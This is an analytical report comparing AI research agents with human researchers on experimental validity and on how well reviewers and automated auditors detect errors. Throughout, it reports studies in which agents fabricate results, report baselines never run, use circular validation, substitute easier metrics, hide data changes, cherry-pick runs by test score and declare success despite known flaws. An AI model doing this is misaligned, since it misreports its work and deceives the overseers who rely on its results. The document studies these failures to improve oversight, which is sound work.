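Papers usually leave out failed experiments and abandoned approaches. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) calls this loss the storytelling tax. Its analysis of 24,008 agent runs on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, found that failed runs, which a paper describing only the successes would omit, accounted for 90.2% of the cost.

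Agents can record negative results and dead ends with little extra effort. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic post from April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that their agents record all of these by default. The team values these "richer logs of science" mainly because they could help later researchers and agents avoid the same dead ends, but the logs could also expose some invalid experiments.

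Readers of a paper can't tell whether the team ran its method once or picked the best of 20 runs, so they can't judge how much of a gain may be luck. With a complete log, they can count the runs without repeating the experiment. *XScientist* (2026) describes a format that preserves bugs and discarded branches for similar reasons. Such a record also shows whether the agent changed the metric midway or silently dropped a baseline that failed.

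But a log helps only if someone reads it. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' solutions than proposing them would have taken. This is encouraging, but checking a finished solution takes less time than checking everything that led to it. Their nine agents worked for a total of 800 hours over five days. Someone reviewing that work ten times as fast as the agents did it would still need 80 hours, or two working weeks.

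*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that detailed logs may also be illegible to human experts, and that relying on them could hinder oversight. He and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Natural Language*, note that a record can contain two experiments without stating how they are related. A reader could read both without realising that the second undermines the first.

Another model could read the log, though it might have the same blind spots as the model that wrote it. This should work fairly well for specific questions, such as how many seeds the agent tried. It might also work for some vague questions, since the model that built Greenblatt's leaky dataset spotted the leak as soon as he asked whether there were any issues.

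The log of an invalid experiment can look reassuring even when it is complete and somebody reads it carefully. The invented lie detector worked on the first attempt, so its log would show no failed runs or dropped baselines to arouse suspicion. It would also show no sign of the difference in length, because the team never ran the experiment that would have revealed it. Ding and colleagues found in their survey that outsiders often don't get the log at all.

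### Research graded by its outcome

Wen and colleagues think people should examine fewer experiments individually and put more effort into the tests that experiments must pass. They call a research problem outcome-gradable if a score on held-out data can measure success. On one such problem, training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, their agents outscored methods that the researchers had tuned by hand. They conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations.

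This could save a lot of expert time, because a specialist who spends a month on one good evaluation can then use it to judge a thousand methods. Some of the necessary tests already exist. Anthropic chose the ten kinds of misbehaviour for its August 2026 experiment partly because public benchmarks can measure many such failures, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. Anthropic contrasts these failures with harder problems, such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't say.

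Carlsmith gives a more general reason for optimism in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. He counts much alignment research as normal science, which requires people to interpret results, unlike what he calls "number-go-up" research, where they ask only whether a metric improved. But further experiments and sometimes mathematics can show that an interpretation is wrong. Conceptual research, such as designing an overall safety strategy, can't be tested this way.

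He thinks empirical alignment research even has an advantage over biology and physics, because researchers can inspect a model's internals, change them, and repeat an experiment at computer speed. A researcher who thinks a probe detects deception, for instance, can predict how it will respond to honest sarcasm and then test that prediction.

Carlsmith hopes that agents can do much of this empirical work first and use it to improve the evaluation of conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the model's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find them. Success on questions with known answers would be some evidence that the same methods work on questions whose answers are unknown.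 He adds that companies have a commercial reason to solve much of this problem, since agents that flatter or cheat their evaluators also hold back capabilities research.

But a grade is only as valid as the evaluation that produces it. If the lie-detector team had let agents compete for the best score on its 1,000 test transcripts, the agents could have done very well by measuring the length of each transcript. Competition also makes such flaws more harmful, because agents search for anything that raises the score. Wen and colleagues had tried to remove shortcuts from their tasks, but their agents found several that no researcher on the team had predicted, such as that the most frequent answer to a mathematics problem was often correct.

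Outcome grading therefore still depends on someone's judgement that the score represents the safety property. Experts can examine one shared evaluation much more closely than a thousand separate experiments, but any flaw they miss will affect every experiment that uses it.

Some outcomes are also too dangerous to observe, as Griffin argues in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*. Bowkis and colleagues note that a safety assessment may be wrong even if all its evidence is correct, because the assessor has misjudged how the pieces of evidence depend on one another. Carlsmith likewise regards a safety case as partly conceptual.

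### Three questions of fact

The two sides disagree about three quantities that researchers can at least try to measure:

- Frequency (f): what share of AI-written experiments are invalid, compared with human experiments on similar questions?
- Detection (d): what share of the invalid experiments do human or machine reviewers catch?
- Correction (c): what share of the remaining invalid experiments do later tests expose, such as controls, new held-out data and replications?

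The share of experiments that are invalid and stay undiscovered is

f × (1 − d) × (1 − c)

In the earlier invented example of training for approval, review missed 11 errors per 100 experiments by agents and 6 per 100 by human authors. If later tests exposed half of the human authors' errors, 3 would remain. The same tests would have to expose about 73% of the agents' errors to leave only 3.

Bowkis and colleagues focus mainly on detecting errors, which Chen's proposal is meant to improve. Carlsmith's argument depends more on correcting them. Success at one may not make up for failure at the other, because an assumption that keeps reviewers from noticing an error can also shape the test meant to expose it.

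## How often AI-written experiments are invalid, and how often human ones are

Nobody has measured the share of invalid experiments in the same way for agents and for people. Researchers have instead counted related faults, such as papers that contradict their own code, tests that could not have shown an idea to be wrong, and mistakes in published formulas. The rates range from 5% to over 80%, depending on the fault and the agent.

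### Papers that contradict their own code

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 117 computer science papers against the files behind them. The papers were written by three coding agents: Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code with Moonshot AI's K2.5. Each agent made three attempts at each of 13 topics, which included interpretability, computer vision and compiler optimisation. On each attempt, the agent chose its own question, planned and ran the experiments, and wrote the paper, with only short general guidelines. A paper cost about $9 on average.

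Two of the researchers then examined each paper together with its code and logs. They recorded a mismatch if a number in the paper differed from the saved output, or if the paper described a setting or component that the code didn't have. They also looked for false references, experiments too small or narrow to support a conclusion, and departures from the agent's plan.

| Agent | Paper contradicts files | False references | Underpowered | Departs from plan |
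|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5% | 8% | 41% | 21% |
| Claude Code | 31% | 36% | 26% | 18% |
| Kimi Code | 77% | 72% | 82% | 33% |

Each agent wrote 39 papers, so the 5% for Codex is two papers. The 95% confidence intervals are about 1% to 17% for Codex, 19% to 46% for Claude Code and 62% to 87% for Kimi Code. They are somewhat too narrow because three papers on one topic aren't fully independent, but the differences in the first column are too large to be due to chance.

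Some of the mismatches were fabrications. Kimi Code made up results and reported baselines it had never run, and Claude Code occasionally made up results when an experiment failed. Fabricated results are worse than most silent bugs, but anyone with the files can find them.

A paper can match its code and still be worthless as evidence. The invented lie-detector team, for example, would have reported its 94% accurately. A paper might also misstate a setting without affecting its conclusion. Codex's 5% mismatch rate therefore means only that it nearly always reported what it had done. Its experiments were often limited, with one small dataset or a single random seed, and it frequently described its papers as pilot studies. Of the three agents, Codex had the lowest rate of mismatches and Claude Code had the lowest rate of underpowered experiments.

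Zhang and colleagues also had AI reviewers score the papers. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which reads only the manuscript, scores papers from 0 to 10. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45, about the same as the 5.42 the team estimated for an average human submission to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The three coding agents then reviewed every paper with access to its code and logs. Average scores fell by 0.85 for Claude Code, 0.42 for Codex and 0.86 for Kimi Code.

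The code probably exposed problems that were not apparent from the manuscripts, given how many mismatches the researchers found by hand. But the second group of reviewers also used different models and instructions, and a stricter reviewer could give lower scores even without looking at the code. To isolate the effect of seeing the code, the team would need the same reviewers to score the papers once with it and once without. The human papers were not reviewed with their code, so nobody knows how far their scores would have fallen.

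### Experiments that could not have failed

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* looks more directly at invalid methods. It turned 100 published papers from seven scientific fields into research tasks. Each task description included what scientists already knew and the problem that remained, but not the original paper's method or findings. Eight combinations of agent software and model each attempted every task once, for a total of 800 runs.

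The team identified kinds of failure by reading, without a checklist. Experts went through complete runs, including code and logs, wrote down whatever had gone wrong, and grouped their notes into 45 patterns. Three experts then labelled the same 50 runs separately and revised the definitions over five rounds, until their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.85. (Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.)

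An AI judge labelled all 800 runs. It could open every file and run code, and it had to support each fault it reported with checkable evidence, such as a line in a log or an exact value. On the 50 runs that the experts had labelled, 85% of the judge's labels were correct, and it found 81% of the failures that the experts had found.

It reported an average of 16 patterns per run. Four of them bear directly on validity:

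- In 69.0% of runs, the agent relied on circular validation or a similar shortcut, for example by testing its idea on something that couldn't have contradicted it.
- In 68.1%, it replaced the measure that the task called for with one it could satisfy.
- In 52.5%, it presented an experiment as a test of a hypothesis that the experiment didn't test.
- In 82.5%, it found a serious flaw during its own final review and reported the conclusion anyway.

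The first pattern nearly matches this report's definition of an invalid experiment. In a hypothetical example, an agent claims that its monitor detects sabotage. The agent has no real cases, so it generates some from a template that contains the phrases the monitor searches for. The monitor would catch nearly all of these cases even if it were useless against real sabotage.

In a real example of the last pattern, an agent tested whether a simple, interpretable model could predict a building's heating and cooling load better than a neural network. It split the data correctly by date and found that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network had barely trained. Its R² was 0.076, where 0 means no better than always predicting the average and 1 means perfect prediction, and the agent noted that such networks typically exceed 0.6. In its review section, it called the headline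 finding "uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or added a simple baseline with one line of code, but it did neither and still reported the 22.4% figure at the start of the abstract.

These rates are uncertain, and the 69.0% could be off by quite a lot in either direction. The team validated the judge on the same 50 runs the experts had used to refine their definitions, and the judge's instructions included rules drawn from earlier rounds of labelling, so the judge may be less accurate on the other 750 runs. The team also reports only the judge's overall agreement with the experts, not its accuracy on each pattern. The team acknowledges that limits on time and tokens may have caused some of the agents' failures.

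The team contrasts its agents with a human researcher, who would have to fix a broken baseline before publication. But it didn't label any human work, and people don't always fix their baselines either, as the underreported starting scores in reinforcement learning papers show.

### Negative results from weak tests

An experiment can also fail to test a claim because it is too small to notice an effect. Suppose a test has a 20% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. It will find nothing 80% of the time if the effect exists and 95% of the time if it doesn't. A negative result therefore changes the odds against the effect by a factor of only

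0.95 / 0.80 ≈ 1.19

which is hardly any evidence. An agent that reports "no effect" after such a test has much the same problem as the lie-detector team.

This was a large part of what went wrong when Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished conference submissions (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). One question was about the personas a language model can adopt and how well researchers can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from what a model for spreadsheet-like tables can handle. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days on each question, $3,000 of model usage, rented graphics processors and web access. The researchers who wrote the submissions then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing them for a conference.

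The agents did all the engineering. They debugged their rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Beforehand, 9 of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

On the second question, the agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original study, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent's own AI reviewer had already objected that six hand-designed statistics couldn't establish a general negative. In both runs, the agents tended to answer such criticism by adding caveats instead of running a better experiment, though they had time for one. In the persona run, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but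 settled on a method after five, and both agents finished with more than half of their usage budget unused.

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their results more attractive. The agents dropped several appealing claims after tests contradicted them. In the second run, a replication seemed to reverse the main finding until the agent rechecked its statistics and found a mistake.

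Two rejections can't establish a rate. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. They objected to the writing and the lack of originality as well as the evidence, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean that an experiment was invalid. Another run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, ended in much the same way, so the outcome is less likely to be a quirk of one model.

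### How much depends on the agent

Some kinds of error are much more common with some agents than with others. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Kimi Code's papers contradicted their files about 15 times as often as Codex's. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* found invented results in 3 of 100 runs with Claude Opus 4.8, 3 of 100 with Claude Sonnet 5, and 36 of 100 with Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max.

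The total number of failure patterns per run varied much less, from about 14 for Opus 4.8 to 18 for Qwen3.7-max. Circular validation was among the ten most common patterns for every model. Stronger models seem to invent far fewer results but still test their ideas badly. The two Opus 4.8 papers that the original authors rejected fit this description.

That is roughly what Bowkis and colleagues would expect if training removes the errors that are easiest to see. But the comparison is between models from different companies, and nobody followed one model through training. Some of the remaining faults were also easy to find. The agent in the heating study, for example, stated its own objection in the report, after the abstract.

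Zhang and colleagues had Codex repeat its eight most computationally demanding topics on more powerful processors, and its average score from the reviewers with file access fell from 4.51 to 4.26. They concluded that Codex was limited by its ability to design experiments, not by computing power.

Some widely cited failure rates come from much older agents. In 2025, Jansen and colleagues reported that 6 of the 19 discoveries claimed by CodeScientist, a system for automated experiments, survived review. Reviewers wanted the discoveries to be new as well as sound, so the other 13 weren't necessarily invalid. Trehan and Chopra, in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe giving four projects, one of them in AI safety, to a team of agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code. Three failed during implementation or evaluation, and the fourth led to a paper at a conference for AI-written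 research. Four projects are too few to support a percentage. The agents repeatedly tended to declare success despite obvious failures, and Greenblatt saw something similar in later Claude models.

### Studies that rate agents as highly as people

The most favourable evidence for agents comes from a 2026 study of 936 AI-written papers. According to Times Higher Education, 936 agents worked in human-run laboratories for 12 weeks. People chose the broad themes, such as interpretability and the later stages of language-model training. The agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses, and they exchanged criticism and code in chat rooms. In a blind comparison, their papers scored higher than recent human preprints on experimental rigour, how well the claims fitted the evidence, reproducibility detail and clarity.

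If those scores reflect what the agents did, their experiments may already be more careful than typical human work. The agents often corrected their preliminary claims in public, and one withdrew its headline finding in front of the other agents as soon as it discovered the mistake.

But at least some of the ratings came from language models that had read only the text, and a paper can be well written even if the experiment was careless. In the same study, the agents often overlooked errors in their experimental code when reviewers relied on the manuscript alone. A journal that the agents set up in the final week ran the code and caught flaws that text-only review had missed.

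The agents also chose easier questions. They mostly studied small models and minor variations on existing benchmarks, and only 20% of their papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human ones. Rigor is easier in a study of a small change to a familiar test, so an experienced researcher who took on the same questions might have scored just as well or better.

Acceptance by an AI reviewer is even weaker evidence. *ScientistTwo* (2026) describes a research agent whose papers met the acceptance standard in 91.9% of cases with one automated reviewer and 72.1% with the Stanford Agentic Reviewer. The second figure is less impressive because the Stanford reviewer also favours many rejected human papers. When Zhang and colleagues classified its reviews of ICLR papers, it favoured acceptance for 76% of those the conference had accepted and 52% of those it had rejected.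 In another evaluation, cited in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), 10 of 37 manuscripts from autonomous systems passed automated review, and human reviewers then found fabricated or unsupported claims in accepted work.

MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark of 201 open-ended research tasks taken from machine-learning workshops, uses language models to grade each stage of the work and the finished papers. Such grades can rank agents, but they don't measure how many of the experiments were invalid.

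### Errors in human papers

People also publish many errors. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to check 2,500 papers from two leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and from the journal TMLR. The first pass looked for objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicted the text. The second removed doubtful findings and marked mistakes that might affect a result or seriously confuse a reader.

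The checker found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one mistake in 99.2% of papers. Most were minor. It reported at least one potentially substantive mistake in 24% of the ICLR papers, 31% of the NeurIPS papers and 36% of the TMLR papers. One mistake was to give a dataset's size as 30 million pairs of texts, when it had about 0.3 million.

Bianchi and colleagues checked 316 of the reported mistakes by hand and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. They also planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them on average. Applying both figures to the whole collection gives a rough estimate of

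4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5

objective mistakes per paper. This assumes that the checker does equally well on planted and natural errors. It also assumes that the hand-checked papers were typical, although the team drew them only from papers with a potentially substantive mistake.

The checker was instructed to ignore experimental design, so none of this shows what share of human experiments are invalid. It could have found no mistakes in a paper on the invented lie detector. More than half of the mistakes it did find were in the mathematics.

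The average number of mistakes per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, and it still rose when the team checked only the first ten pages of each paper. By 2025 many authors could use language models for writing and code, so the later papers aren't a purely human baseline. The study can't show whether AI assistance contributed to the rise.

The volunteers who used agents to check ICML 2026 papers tried to reproduce results instead of looking for mistakes in the text. They examined 35,908 claims from 2,226 papers. According to the summary of Abid's post, 51% of the papers had at least one verified claim, and 23% had at least one falsified or contested claim. Only 266 papers, or 12%, reproduced in full.

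The other 88% are not necessarily failures, because missing files prevented some tests and many volunteers could only run a smaller version of the original experiment. The verdicts also conflicted. In a Hugging Face post, a participant counted 405 claims that an automated judge had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another, although the same model judged every logbook. In one example, a mathematical claim concerned the value α = 2/3. One agent tested that value and found the claim false, while another tested only four smaller values.

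The company SAI Labs separately tried to reproduce claims from 168 papers selected for talks at the same conference. Of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, its agents reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only eight. Thirty-four papers passed a lower threshold, which Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports as more than two claims and Inc. Russia reports as more than two out of every five. Some failures to reproduce a result could be due to the agents' mistakes.

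The reviews of leakage come closer to measuring how often people design invalid experiments. Their rates range from about 15% of papers in neuroimaging to 91% in law, but the reviews mostly cover fields where someone already suspected a problem.

### Why subtracting the rates gives nonsense

With this many figures available, it is easy to pick a pair that supports either side.

| Work examined | Fault counted | Who looked, and at what | Rate |
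|---|---|---|---|
| 39 papers by Codex (Zhang and colleagues) | Paper contradicts its files | Researchers, with code and logs | 5% |
| 39 papers by Kimi Code (Zhang and colleagues) | Paper contradicts its files | Researchers, with code and logs | 77% |
| 800 agent runs (*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*) | Circular validation or a similar shortcut | AI judge, with all files | 69% |
| 2,500 published papers (Bianchi and colleagues) | A potentially substantive objective mistake | AI checker, with the paper only | 24% to 36%, depending on venue |
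| 2,226 ICML papers (Abid) | A falsified or contested claim | Volunteers' agents and an AI judge | 23% |
| 119 evaluations of EEG classifiers (Racz and Csukly) | Leakage | Researchers, with the paper only | 62% |

Codex's 5% can't be meaningfully compared with the 62% for EEG studies, nor Kimi Code's 77% with the 23% from ICML, because the two rates in each pair cover different faults. The first comparison would suggest that agents are far more careful than people, and the second would suggest the opposite.

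Even if everyone agreed on what to count, unequal scrutiny could reverse the result. Suppose 30% of human experiments and 20% of agents' experiments are invalid. Reviewers who read only the human papers catch a fifth of the invalid ones, while auditors with full access to the agents' files catch four-fifths. The observed rates are then

- Human authors: 0.30 × 0.2 = 6%
- Agents: 0.20 × 0.8 = 16%

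and agents look much worse although they made fewer errors. The studies in the table have much the same imbalance.

The published human papers also leave out many of the worst attempts, because a researcher who notices a broken baseline may abandon the project and a conference may reject other flawed work. The studies of agents mostly count every run. A fair comparison would either include the human attempts that never became papers or count only the agent papers that a similar review had accepted.

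The tasks also differ. The 800 runs covered seven sciences, while the 117 papers covered computer science from operating systems to privacy. Neither collection was mainly about AI safety. The persona question and one of Trehan and Chopra's four projects are closer to AI safety, but each is a single case. If safety claims are harder to check than most, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, error rates from other fields may underestimate how often both agents and people make errors in safety research.

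Zhang and colleagues tested Opus 4.6, and the later studies used Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since replaced both. The older rates could easily be too high for current agents, especially the rates of invented results, which already vary widely between models. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with newer models on more papers.

### The missing matched comparison

A proper comparison would give people and agents the same questions. Researchers have compared performance this way, but not validity. In PaperBench, agents replicate machine-learning papers from scratch, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that on one subset of the tasks an agent from early 2025 scored 27%, compared with 41% for people. On other AI research tasks, agents of that period did better than experts under short time limits and worse under long ones, so a study of validity should use more than one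 time limit.

Another experiment cited there shows why it matters who chooses the question. Reviewers judged a language model's research ideas to be more novel than those of human researchers. After experts carried out both sets of ideas, that advantage disappeared, and reviewers rated the projects based on human ideas higher. Because people ran all the experiments, researchers could separate the quality of the ideas from the quality of the work. To compare how well people and agents run experiments, researchers would give both the same idea.

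For safety research, the organisers could start with a list of claims such as "this probe detects deception" or "this training method reduces sycophancy". They would have a human team and an agent each test every claim with the same models, data and computing budget, and would keep every attempt, including abandoned ones. An editor would then put all the papers and code into a common style, so auditors couldn't easily tell who wrote them.

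The auditors would use one definition of an invalid experiment for both groups. Because reading alone would miss some errors, they should also run new experiments where possible, such as the equal-length test for a lie detector or the random-reward control for a training method. The organisers would have to decide in advance how to treat people who use AI assistants, since a human team without them is no longer very realistic.

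Such a study would have to be large. A simple comparison needs about 290 experiments from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between invalidity rates of 20% and 30% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference between 20% and 40% would take about 80 from each group. Pairing people and agents on the same questions could reduce these numbers somewhat. Kirgis and colleagues covered only two questions, because reviewing each paper took days and required experts in its exact subject.

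## Whether reviewers and machines detect the errors

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two research agents for four kinds of bad practice and then measured how well another model could detect those practices. The agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, are open-source systems that turn a task description into a finished paper.

The team invented a task so that no model could have trained on it. Each example is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A row satisfies a hidden rule if it meets all of several conditions, such as "exactly three triangles", "the fourth symbol is red" or "an even number of squares". The agent must build a classifier that predicts whether a row satisfies the rule.

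### Four tests of research agents

Luo and colleagues tested whether the agents would favour easy benchmarks. They offered each agent 20 datasets at five levels of difficulty, with meaningless five-letter names and the best existing score on each, and asked it to pick four. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. The team shuffled the list each time, so this was close to choosing at random. The AI Scientist v2 tended to pick datasets with high existing scores. It made 47% of its picks from the easiest level, compared with 18% when the list gave no scores.

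For the leakage test, the team secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random. Random flips can't be predicted, so a classifier built without leakage should score no more than about 80% or 70%, respectively. The test works as a control because the team knew this limit beforehand. A higher score would suggest that the agent had trained on the test data.

Neither agent trained on the test data. But in five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only a sample of the supplied data or made up its own, and four of those runs reported accuracies between 97% and 100%. Its papers did not always mention the change. Agent Laboratory altered the data in two of its 20 runs and disclosed neither case. (The control could still have missed a small leak in a run that scored well below the limit, and several Agent Laboratory runs scored about 50%, no better than guessing.)

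The metric test offered two equally reasonable ways to score a classifier. Both have the form

weighted accuracy = Σ cᵢ × rᵢ / Σ cᵢ

where rᵢ is 1 if the classifier is right about row i and 0 if it is wrong. In one metric, cᵢ is the number of different shapes in the row, and in the other it is the number of different colours. By flipping labels only on rows with all four shapes, or only on rows with all four colours, the team could lower one score more than the other and see whether the agents reported just the higher one.

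Reviewers and machines didn't detect the errors. Agent Laboratory's choice of metric depended on which one the instructions mentioned first, and it sometimes reported only the lower score. The AI Scientist v2 used metrics other than the two in the instructions in 16 of 40 runs.

The most serious failure was in how the agents chose which result to report. Each agent tries several approaches and scores them internally to select the best. Luo and colleagues gave this scoring step five candidate projects, ranked by their training and validation results. In one version, the test results followed the same ranking. In the other, the team reversed the test results, so the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test result.

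| Candidate selected | Agent Laboratory, same order | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, same order | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best training and validation results | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst training and validation results | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

An agent that ignored test results would have made much the same choices in both versions. The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst candidate about half the time when that candidate had the best test score. In normal operation, it therefore picks the luckiest of several runs, and the paper it writes can leave out the others. Both agents ran on models from 2025, so newer agents may do better.

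### What an auditor needs to see

Luo and colleagues then asked whether an automated auditor could catch these four problems. For each problem, they assembled 200 of the agents' projects, half with it and half without, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, and its prompt described the problem and how to recognise it. The model judged each project twice, once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code as well.

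| Problem | Accuracy, paper only | Accuracy, with logs and code | Problems found, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused metric | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78% | 30% |

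The auditor did about as well as chance when it had only the paper. This is partly because of how the team made its examples. The agents had produced few or no cases of leakage, so the team planted some by changing the code and the logs. If the paper stayed the same, it contained nothing for the auditor to find. But a reviewer is in the same position when an author has made the mistake without knowing it.

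An accuracy of 74% is less useful when far fewer than half of all projects have a given problem, as may be the case in practice. Suppose 100 of 1,000 projects have leakage. At the rates in the table, the auditor would catch 83 of them but also flag 198 of the 900 clean ones, so about 70% of the projects it flagged would be clean. If the four checks erred independently, a flawless project that went through all of them would have about a three-in-four chance of at least one false alarm.

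Still, the study gives the clearest evidence that artifacts help, because the same model did the audit with and without them. Zhang and colleagues found that scores dropped when reviewers were given the files behind AI-written papers, but the reviewers were also different, so the files may not explain the whole drop.

### Three separate skills

A reviewer may need up to three skills to catch an invalid experiment. Suppose a team trains a lie detector on 5,000 transcripts from 50 scenarios.

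- The paper says that the team split the transcripts at random. The reviewer has to spot a stated flaw, namely that transcripts from one scenario will end up in both training and test data.
- The paper says that the team held out whole scenarios, but the code splits the transcripts at random. Only someone who examines the artifacts can find this flaw.
- The reviewer knows about the random split and has to judge whether it changes the conclusion. If the scenarios hardly differ, it may not matter.

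Luo and colleagues' comparison mainly concerns flaws in the artifacts. Most other studies give a reviewer only the text of a paper.

### Spotting flaws in the text

The usual method is to plant errors in a paper and count how many the reviewer reports. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 preprints, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, all posted after the tested models' training data ended. The errors were wrong mathematics, wrong numbers, misrepresented citations, and general faults such as a method that doesn't match the results. Each type came in subtle, clear and blatant forms. A subtle numerical error might change the second decimal place of a figure in the abstract, while a blatant one might make percentages add up to more than 100.

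Twelve AI reviewers then read the papers. Some were single models given a one-sentence request for a referee report, and others were the same models given 978 lines of instructions. The team also tested its own system, Skepthical, which runs code to check numbers, uses algebra software to check equations, and retrieves cited papers.

| Reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning |
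|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short request | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short request | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed instructions | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short request | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed instructions | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on conference reviews | 1.1% | 1.7% |

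Whether AI can review papers depends heavily on the model. Given the same short prompt, GPT-5.5 found about five times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model trained specifically on human reviews found almost none, and it may have learned to imitate how reviews sound without learning to check the papers.

The instructions mattered as much as the tools. Zubeldia and colleagues ran Claude Code, a coding agent, once with a short request and once with detailed instructions, giving it the same access to Python and online papers. With the short request, it found 28.8% of the astrophysics errors and never wrote a script to check a calculation. With the detailed instructions, it wrote 21 scripts and found 61.0%. It never looked up a cited paper in either case. Skepthical, a system that has to retrieve cited papers, caught 46.7% of the false citations in astrophysics, while no other system caught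 more than 26.7%. If a conference gave its AI reviewer a code repository, the reviewer could easily fail to open the files in the same way.

Most systems raised few false alarms on clean copies of the papers. Apart from two small open models, less than 9% of each system's complaints about the astrophysics papers were false. On the machine-learning papers, the figure reached 22.7% for one of the single models with detailed instructions. Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. On the machine-learning papers, 67% of those from the stronger systems were false. These percentages are shares of complaints, so they aren't comparable with the rate from Luo and colleagues, who counted the share of clean projects that their auditor flagged.

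Other models decided whether each review had found the planted error, and a person checked those decisions for only one paper. The choice of errors is a bigger limitation. Zubeldia and colleagues left out missing controls and inadequate experiments because these are harder to quantify and generally have no clear right answer. An experiment can be valid even if its abstract misquotes a number, and the invented lie-detector paper could have passed this test with no errors.

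Two benchmarks from 2025 test whether models can find errors in papers. In FLAWS, Xi and colleagues planted errors that invalidate a paper's claims, and a model had to identify and locate them. SPOT, by Son and colleagues, uses real errors that led to a published paper's correction or retraction. According to Luo and colleagues, SPOT showed that models of the time struggled to identify errors reliably. SPOT's errors are more realistic than planted ones, but it includes only errors that somebody had already found.

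### Human reviewers and clinical trials

The most striking comparison with human reviewers comes from medicine. *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*, a preprint from late October 2026, extends an experiment published in 2008. In that experiment, 607 reviewers read clinical trial reports without knowing that the reports contained planted methodological errors, such as a flawed procedure for randomly assigning patients. The reviewers found 27% of the errors.

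A team led by Ruslan Rust at the University of Southern California gave the same reports to 15 language models. According to GeekWeek, a Polish technology site, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors, and even the weakest model found more than half. The old reports may have been in the models' training data, so the team also planted errors in 58 trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training had ended. The best model found 99% of the planted errors.

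These errors resemble invalid experiments more than misquoted numbers do. The results also suggest fast progress. Less than a year earlier, *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) had concluded that models could recognise well-reported items in trial papers but couldn't reliably detect omissions or flaws in the methods. (CONSORT is a standard checklist for reporting randomised trials.) But that study used different papers and a different task, so better models may not account for the whole change.

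The 27% probably understates how well the human reviewers could detect errors. Nobody had asked them to list every error, and a reviewer who found one good reason to reject a paper could stop there. Nihar Shah, a co-author of both Luo and colleagues' study and FLAWS, told *Science* that the comparison was somewhat unfair because a language model keeps checking. Some of the standards the models applied were also less common in 2008.

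A low detection rate for errors can go with a high detection rate for bad papers. Suppose a paper has ten serious flaws and a reviewer has an independent 27% chance of noticing each. The chance of noticing at least one is

1 − 0.73¹⁰ ≈ 0.96

so nearly every reviewer would have grounds to reject it. If the paper has only one flaw, the chance is 27%. A research agent's paper with a single hidden confound is more like the second case, which is why the number of errors planted in each paper matters a great deal.

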